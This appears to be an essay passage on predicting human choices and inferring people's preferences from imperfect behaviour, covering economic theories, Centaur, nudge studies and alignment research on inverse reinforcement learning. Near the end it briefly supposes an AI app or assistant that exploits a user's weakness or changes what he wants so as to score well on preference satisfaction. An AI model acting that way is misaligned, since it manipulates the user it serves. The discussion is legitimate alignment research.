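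The advantage may not extend to gambles described in words. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports several attempts to combine BEAST with machine learning, including one that used BEAST's answers to 20,000 artificial problems as practice data. Language models trained directly on people's choices did better than these hybrids. BEAST needs exact prizes and probabilities, which most descriptions of real decisions do not include.

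### Training in one setting and predicting in another

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that machine learning can now beat classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes, risky choices and people's future jobs and wages. In most such tests, though, the new data resemble the data the model learned from, whereas a finance ministry usually wants to know what will happen under a policy nobody has tried.

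In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression, using valuations of gambles from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. They first trained and tested each of the four on valuations from the same group. Both machine-learning methods beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

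They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error any method could achieve when fitted directly to the second group. A score of 1 is therefore about as good as possible. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, prospect theory's scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. The random forest often did as well as prospect theory, but its worst scores were much worse.

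The difference nearly vanished when Andrews and colleagues looked only at a study of 30 groups in different countries, almost all of which had valued the same 27 gambles. The machine-learning methods worked well for new people but had trouble with new gambles, so the difference did not arise mainly because flexible methods learn the quirks of one group.

A random forest shows why, since it predicts by averaging the answers people gave to similar gambles in its training data. If nobody in those data valued a gamble at more than $50, the forest will never predict a valuation above $50, even for a gamble that pays at least $500. In the version of prospect theory the researchers used, multiplying both prizes by ten multiplies the predicted valuation by ten, which may be somewhat wrong but is a far better guess.

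This is perhaps the best evidence for keeping a simple theory of choice. The theory's assumptions restrict the patterns it can fit, which makes its predictions slightly worse on familiar problems but much better on unfamiliar ones. The evidence supports expected utility as well as prospect theory, since both transferred better than the machine-learning methods. The assumptions can help in this way without describing how people think. The theories' advantage also shrank when the researchers trained each method on three groups instead of one, so a method trained on a wide enough range of gambles might not need much theory.

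### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to provide that range with Centaur, a model they described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks including gambling, memory and learning.

Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models (these are geometric averages, calculated from the log-likelihoods). It also predicted well when the researchers changed a task's story or added an option. People generally respond more slowly when several answers are about equally likely, and Centaur's uncertainty tracked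 nearly 4 million response times better than the specialised models' did.

Critics doubt that Centaur works like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or falsified the instructions for some tasks, Centaur often still predicted the original participants' answers. It had apparently learned to continue patterns in their earlier answers, whatever the task was.

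Sabrina Namazova and colleagues pointed to a related weakness. In the main tests, Centaur was given everything a participant had done so far and predicted only the next choice. Someone simulating an experiment before running it has no such record, so the model must generate every choice itself, basing each on its earlier ones. When Centaur did this, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. A ministry that wants to know how savers will respond to a new tax needs this harder kind of prediction.

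### What an unexplained prediction can show

A model like Centaur shows that people's choices contain regularities that existing theories miss, but not which of those theories' assumptions is wrong. Someone with stable objectives and an unusual way of sampling her memory could be highly predictable, and so could someone who acts from habit and has no stable objectives. Centaur could learn to predict either person's choices without revealing whether that person has stable objectives.

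The size of the gap between a theory and such a model is still informative. The gap is small for simple gambles, as prospect theory's high completeness had already suggested. Centaur's lead over the specialised models suggests that there is more left to explain in other tasks, though part of that lead may come from information in a participant's earlier answers that the specialised models were not designed to use.

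Researchers can also use an unexplained model to improve a theory. Binz and his colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between products after seeing experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur had predicted but a simple theory had not, and used them to develop a theory that combined two heuristics, counting the favourable ratings and following the best expert. The new theory predicted choices about as well as Centaur, and people can understand it. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky started from a theory instead. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, they rewrote BEAST so that a computer could adjust its parameters with the methods used to train neural networks, while each parameter kept its psychological meaning.

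Erev and colleagues suggest holding competitions for explanation as well. Each entrant would describe a model on one page, and independent judges would use the description to work out what the model predicts for new problems. A model would score well only if the judges got its predictions right and those predictions matched what people did. Under this rule, Centaur would probably lose to a much less accurate theory.

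### What experts can forecast

Gambles are convenient for testing theories, but governments and companies mostly want to know how to get people to exercise, pay their taxes or get vaccinated. For these questions, there is usually no formula to test, so predictions have to come from experts familiar with the known biases.

Megastudies test many ideas at once on people in the same setting. Katherine Milkman and colleagues ran one with about 61,000 members of an American gym chain, comparing 53 programmes with a control group, as Works in Progress describes. In some programmes, members learned how many Americans exercise regularly. In others, they received small rewards in points, sometimes with a warning that they would lose the points if they stayed away. The most effective programme offered a bonus for coming back after a missed workout. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased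 visits during the four weeks they lasted, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards.

Public health experts, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast the results, but their forecasts were unrelated to what happened. However, the 61,000 participants were split among so many programmes that each had only about 1,100, so some of the differences between programmes were due to chance, which no theory could have forecast.

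In a later, more precise study of flu vaccination, Milkman's team sent 22 different text reminders to nearly 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers. The reminders raised the vaccination rate by an average of 2 percentage points, from about 29%. Laypeople forecast the relative success of the messages better than behavioural scientists did, but neither group predicted that the most effective reminder would be a pair of texts telling customers that a flu shot was waiting for them.

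Experts do better in some settings. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull task, repeatedly pressing two keys, under various kinds of pay and encouragement. The average forecast came fairly close to the results. Several of the conditions differed only in how much people earned, and the rational-agent model predicts at least the direction of that effect. The text reminders differed in wording, and the model predicts almost nothing about the effect of wording, while the list of biases can support too many different predictions.

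Published research may also have misled the experts about how large the effects usually are. DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared two sets of trials of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave people's options and incentives almost unchanged. One set came from academic journals. The other contained all 126 trials by two large American nudge units, which run such experiments for governments. Those trials covered 23 million people.

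| Source of trials | Average increase in take-up | Increase relative to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small trials make worse. A small trial can detect only a large effect, so if journals mostly publish trials that find an effect, the published effects will be too large on average. Most of the rest comes from differences in the kinds of nudges in the two sets.

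An increase of 1.4 points is worthwhile when changing a letter costs almost nothing. It is also small enough that the uncorrected rational-agent model, which predicts that rewording a letter will make hardly any difference, is less wrong about such nudges than the results published in journals suggested. The model is far worse at predicting the effects of automatic enrolment in pension plans, which are much larger.

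## Whether a person's objectives can be recovered from flawed choices

Many employees stay out of a pension plan if they have to fill in a form to join, but stay in it if the company enrols them automatically. An economist can predict this accurately and still not know whether those employees want to save for retirement, because their behaviour fits either answer.

### A dieter eats cake

A man who says he is on a diet eats a slice of cake at an office party. Suppose the pleasure of eating it is worth 6 to him. The table gives three interpretations of his choice.

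| Reading | Later cost to him | Why he eats the cake |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers the cake | 5 | The pleasure outweighs the cost |
| He has present bias | 8 | He multiplies the later cost by 0.7, so it counts as only 5.6 |
| He slips | 8 | With β = 1, noisy choice gives the worse option a 12% chance |

If a man eats cake because he prefers it, a friend should leave him alone. If he eats it because of present bias, the friend could help by hiding it. If he merely slipped, he needs at most a reminder.

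If eating the cake was a slip, watching him at more parties would reveal it, because he would eat cake only about one time in eight. More parties would not distinguish preference from present bias, because a man without present bias who cares less about his diet, and so puts the cake's harm at 5.6, behaves at every party exactly like the man in the second row. A model could therefore predict all his choices correctly and still be wrong about how much his diet matters to him.

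On the day before the party, present bias shrinks both the pleasure and the downside of eating the cake, to 4.2 and 5.6, so he may ask a colleague to keep it away from him. Most economists would take this request as a sign of present bias, which assumes that the request shows what he really wants and the slice he later eats does not. Perhaps reading fitness magazines makes him too strict when he plans, and he has better judgement at parties. His choices show that he is inconsistent, but not which of them is the mistake.

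### How much rationality interpretation requires

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that nobody can interpret another person without assuming some rationality. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella. She may want to stay dry and expect rain, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Watching her longer doesn't settle which is true, because an observer can keep adjusting her supposed beliefs and desires together. Davidson's answer was a principle of charity, by which the observer assumes that her beliefs are mostly true and fit together reasonably well, and chooses the interpretation that makes the best sense of her. If no interpretation made a creature's beliefs and actions roughly coherent, he thought, we would have no reason to say that it had beliefs or desires.

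On this view, psychologists can discover biases only in people whose behaviour is largely sensible, so they could not discover that people are completely irrational.

Daniel Dennett defended a related idea, which he called the intentional stance. To use it, one treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its position and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants (Dennett, quoted in Armstrong 2019, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*). This works for a chess computer as well as for a person. Someone who knows nothing about the computer's circuits can often predict its next move by looking for the best one.

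Stephen Stich objected in 1981 that we ascribe beliefs even to people who reason badly. A boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. An ideally rational boy would have handed back 13, so the intentional stance does not predict what happened, yet any customer can see that he has made a mistake. Dennett replied that there may be no fact about which mistake it was. The boy might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents or that the lemonade costs 14. The wrong change could also be deliberate, if he wants to keep the two cents.

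Stich thought that we understand other people by assuming they are like us, including in their errors. That fits everyday practice better than assuming they are ideal reasoners, since most of us have got a subtraction wrong and recognise the boy's mistake. But Stich's view doesn't refute much of Davidson's argument, because Davidson asked only for rough rationality, and a boy who can run a lemonade stand has plenty of that. The principle of charity does little to help us choose among the three readings of the dieter, because all of them make him rational enough to interpret.

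### The agent inside the shell

Behavioural economists who advise governments usually say they want to help people get what they themselves want. Since people's actual choices conflict, these economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without making errors.

Health economists, for example, sometimes ask patients what risk of death they would accept for a complete cure. Suppose a man with a chronic illness would accept up to 10%. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, expected utility theory gives life with the illness a utility of 0.9. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to correct answers of this kind for loss aversion and distorted probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 numbers, and his present health as the reference point, the corrected utility is

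w(0.9) / (w(0.9) + λ × w(0.1)) = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65.

A doctor who trusted this figure would recommend an operation with a 20% risk of death to a patient who had said that 10% was his limit. The advice would help him if his reluctance was an error, but not if it was part of what he wanted.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a strange picture of a human being, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its actions. On this view, economists who correct people's choices are trying to find out what the inner agent would have chosen.

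They object that psychologists have found no such agent. In a canteen, for example, customers may tend to choose whatever is at the front of the counter. A customer with full information, perfect attention and complete self-control could still find the cake more appealing when it is in front of him, although an economist may say that he would ignore the position of the food. Good reasoning does not determine whether he should prefer cake or fruit, so there may be no error-free preference to recover.

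Daniel Hausman published a reply in which he separated three claims in the criticism and questioned each: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that economists have little evidence of what they are, and that governments should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. He also distinguished his position from that of the economists being criticised. For Hausman, preferences are evidence of what is good for people, and they are good evidence only when people are well informed and judge well. An economist can therefore discount a confused preference without assuming that the person has an inner rational self with better ones. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

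Hausman's view avoids the inner agent, but it requires the economist to have some idea of what is good for the dieter apart from his choices. Many economists turned to preferences precisely to avoid needing such an idea.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another response, which distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether the person's attitudes fit together). An economist who uses only structural rationality can answer the psychological objection, because she can look for a coherent version of the customer's preferences without claiming that any process in his head would produce it. However, preferring cake and preferring fruit are both coherent if the preference stays the same whatever the layout, so she cannot choose between them on coherence alone.

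Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method in 2009 that ranks options using a person's choices, without trying to infer hidden preferences. Under their rule, an option x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If the canteen customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is in front, neither ranks above the other. If he never takes a stale roll when either is available, both rank above the roll.

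The rule also works with money. Suppose he will pay $3 for cake at the front of the counter and $1 for cake at the back. If the canteen stops selling cake, he is worse off by either valuation with 50 cents in compensation and better off by either with $4. With $2 the rule gives no answer, because his choices don't show whether that is enough to compensate him.

To leave fewer such gaps, Bernheim would exclude choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. The tables in his later experiments could reveal such misunderstandings. A misunderstanding is a better reason to exclude a choice than a violation of expected utility theory alone. This approach does not help with the dieter, though, because he understands his options.

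Sugden would rather stop looking for true preferences. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which concerns arrangements that people could each agree to. Thoma (2020), discussing the same book, finds his criticism of the usual approach powerful. A canteen that sells both cake and fruit suits a customer whose wants vary from day to day, but it does less for the man who asked his colleague to hide the cake.

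### Three planners that fit the same behaviour

AI researchers face the dieter's problem in a more general form. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Another program can then pursue that reward, perhaps more skilfully than the person did. Most of these methods assume that people are either perfectly rational or rational apart from random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a program could learn without knowing how rational the person is.

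They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. If π is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the program's task easier by assuming that it already has π. For the dieter, π includes every cake he would eat or refuse and everything he would say about his diet. The program still has to split π into what he wants and how he pursues it, and at least three simple splits fit π perfectly.

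| Planner | Reward for what he does | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: always takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

Under the perfect planner, all his choices are correct; under the anti-rational planner, they are all mistakes; and under the indifferent planner, he wants nothing. Every possible reward function fits his behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and still produces his choices. If the program cannot rule any of these reward functions out, then whatever it does for him, the result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome according to at least one of them.

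More observation cannot help, because the program already has π. Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest theory that fits, so Armstrong and Mindermann tried that next. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward.

Suppose the shortest program that produces π is 1,000,000 bits long. Applying any planner that fits to its reward also produces π, so a description of the two cannot be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits. Each pair in the table consists of π plus a brief instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever π contains and 0 otherwise". If that instruction takes 100 bits, all three pairs are within about 100 bits of the length of π, which puts them among the simplest pairs that fit.

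Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account of the dieter from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the reverse of that reward. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The same choices can fit a fairly competent person who wants to be healthy or a fairly incompetent person who wants to be ill. Reversing both the goal and the competence makes the description barely longer, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

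Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only computer languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They need this restriction because a program's length depends on its language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible description is very short. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible description is longer than the three in the table, because it must contain judgements that π does not, such as how far an irrelevant number distorts what someone will pay for wine, and why it distorts the price of chocolate more. People disagree about such judgements. When Paul Slovic and Tversky showed participants arguments about Allais's choices in 1974, some changed their minds about which answer was rational.

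The main problem remains even if the sensible description isn't longer, because the reversed one is just as short. A program needs some further assumption about what people want or how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption because it cannot come from observation alone. Humans evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

Asking the dieter what he wants doesn't settle the question, because his answer is part of π, and a planner that makes him lie about his wishes fits it too. Believing him is a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one. Davidson's principle of charity is another. It rules out the anti-rational planner, but applied without restraint it selects the perfect planner, under which nobody has any biases. Armstrong accepts this, writing that an AI with perfect predictions of human behaviour could conclude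 that humans are fully rational, and that "it would not be wrong".

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum objected that simplicity might still favour a physical person competently pursuing good ends over one incompetently pursuing bad ends. Armstrong answered that having a preference is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a physical fact about someone. All the planners in the table work equally well for prediction, which was Dennett's purpose, but the difference between them is enormous when the purpose is to satisfy the person's preferences, as it is here.

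That answer may go too far. If neuroscientists found one system in the brain that sets goals and another that plans how to reach them, the split between goals and planning would be less arbitrary than it is in the table. But someone would still have to decide that the dieter's goals are the ones the first system sets, which might include eating sugar.

### Why the model of mistakes matters most

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described much the same obstacle a few years earlier. He imagined giving a program unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asking it only for a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem and thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

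Christiano explains that a program only has to copy an expert to do a task as well as she does, and a more accurate model of her makes a better copy. To do better than she does, the program needs a way to identify which parts of her behaviour to drop. Only a model of her mistakes can provide this, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

A program that analysed a club chess player's games could tell her blunders from her good moves, because everyone knows that she is trying to win. Nobody has a comparable standard for someone running a company or designing a city. Accurate prediction cannot provide one, because a model can predict a person's mistakes perfectly without identifying them as mistakes.

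Christiano accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that anyone will extend them to everything people do, because people are not simply rational agents plus random noise. He thinks a principled answer to what the brain optimises, if anyone found one, would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what the dieter wants help with.

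### How a wrong model of the person distorts the result

In practice researchers do assume a model of the person, so it matters how much error a somewhat wrong model causes. Suppose the dieter has present bias and his choices are noisy. He weighs a pleasure of 6 against a discounted cost of 5.6, and eats cake at about 60% of parties. A program that accounts for the noise but not the present bias will infer a cost of 5.6, when the true cost is 8. If his bias were half as strong, so that he multiplied later costs by 0.85, the program would infer 6.8 and the error would be half as large.

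That is the encouraging case, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a general version of it. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour.

They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual probabilities of each action agree. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. If the conditions hold, a more accurate model of how people choose lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred objectives.

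The main condition is roughly that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising that reward further does not make the action more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that the condition fails in one simple navigation problem but holds for many natural biases. In tests on small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, one of which used data from human players, slightly wrong models did not produce large errors.

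They also proved that when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model can be almost exactly right everywhere and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the precise actions in the record. These differences are too narrow to matter on average, but the program learns only from those actions. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely in real life.

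But a small error in the reward can still lead to a bad decision. The program that infers a cost of 5.6 will buy the dieter cake, because 6 is more than 5.6, although by his own reckoning each slice leaves him 2 worse off. With the weaker bias, it infers 6.8 and correctly doesn't buy the cake. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, and they measured errors in the reward itself because some environments greatly amplify small ones.

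They also assumed that a program with the right model of the person would find a unique reward. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. It applies once someone has made a roughly correct assumption about how people err, and behaviour alone cannot confirm that assumption. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have programs learn people's biases along with their objectives, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

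Inferring a person's objectives seems to depend more on identifying the right kind of bias than on how biased the person is. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward, without noticing a larger one farther away. A program that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. With the correct model, irrational behaviour was sometimes more informative than perfect behaviour. A perfect chooser takes the better option however small the difference, but a noisy chooser makes more mistakes when the options are close, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap.

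A program can also misjudge which options a person had. If the fruit had run out before the dieter reached the table, for example, his slice of cake would be weak evidence about his diet. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a flashy package because she cannot properly evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that overlooks this will conclude that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true objectives, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

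### Giving up preferences as the target

Some researchers conclude that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject four assumptions they find throughout the field: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

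They argue, in part, that a utility function leaves out too much. It ranks every pair of options, but someone may be unable to rank poverty in a democracy against material security without political freedom. This differs from valuing the two equally, because then an extra $100 a year on one side would settle the matter, and for many people it would not. Rewards assigned separately to each moment also have trouble representing promises, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier.

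They also hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values as needed. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health, pleasure and politeness to the colleague who baked the cake, then weighs these against each other as far as possible and decides. A program given the dieter's reasons might predict what he would want at a funeral, but a program given only his ranking of cake and fruit could not.

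Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address the problem of error with resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A program that assumes this can treat a quick choice as weaker evidence than a considered one, and it has grounds to reject the anti-rational planner. They think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea, and objected that it seemed extremely difficult in practice and wrongly took human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection applies to versions that explain biases by our ancestors' surroundings, but not to one that only accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. Even so, resource rationality is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it would not settle whether the dieter prefers the cake, since he needs hardly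 any thought to eat it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant, for example, would not exploit its user's weakness for cake, even if he always gave in. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds another reason for such standards. If people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems, a system can satisfy its user by changing what he wants. For example, an app that taught the dieter to stop caring about his health would score well on preference satisfaction.

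A defender of the preference-based approach has two good replies. First, a program can handle incomplete rankings without abandoning utility, by keeping a range of utility functions and acting only where they agree, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does. Second, a good assistant still has to find out what its user wants. The standard forbids exploiting a weakness, so the assistant must first decide whether the cake is a weakness or a pleasure. The proposal improves on simply maximising whatever a program has inferred, but it still requires the inference.

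### Whether language models overestimate human rationality

Language models have implicit assumptions about people, learned mostly from text. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what the humans had chosen.

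Liu and colleagues then reversed the task. They gave the models 47 choices between sets of sweets and had them judge how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People make such judgements almost exactly as if others chose rationally, so the models interpreted choices as people do, in a way that does not match how people behave.

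Those models are now obsolete, and the newer evidence is mixed. Economists at HSE University and the University of Lausanne had several models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play a guessing game against people, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. In the usual version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all work that out, the best guess is 22, and players who continue the reasoning indefinitely reach 0. Most people stop after a step or two. The models often guessed as if people would take more steps, and lost by playing "too smart", according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*.

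Other studies look at what language models choose for themselves, which matters if researchers use them as stand-ins for people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that their choices generally agreed with expected utility theory. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering maximised expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Prompts that described mild fear shifted models' choices in the same direction as people's, but so much further that the models never gambled.

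Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested more recent models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. All twelve models picked the expensive product more often when it was a treat, as people do. In the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models where the researchers could measure these two changes, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both. An economist who used such a model to simulate shoppers could correctly predict which way their choices would shift and still misjudge how much they would pay for quality.

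None of the newer studies repeats Liu and colleagues' test of how models infer what someone wants, so they don't show whether current models still treat people as more rational than they are. If they do, the error will be hard to notice, because the interpretations of a model that judges others as we do will seem sensible to the people checking them. Such a model has acquired some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone does not supply. For example, it could infer from the dieter finishing his slice that he wanted it, and most of his colleagues would agree.
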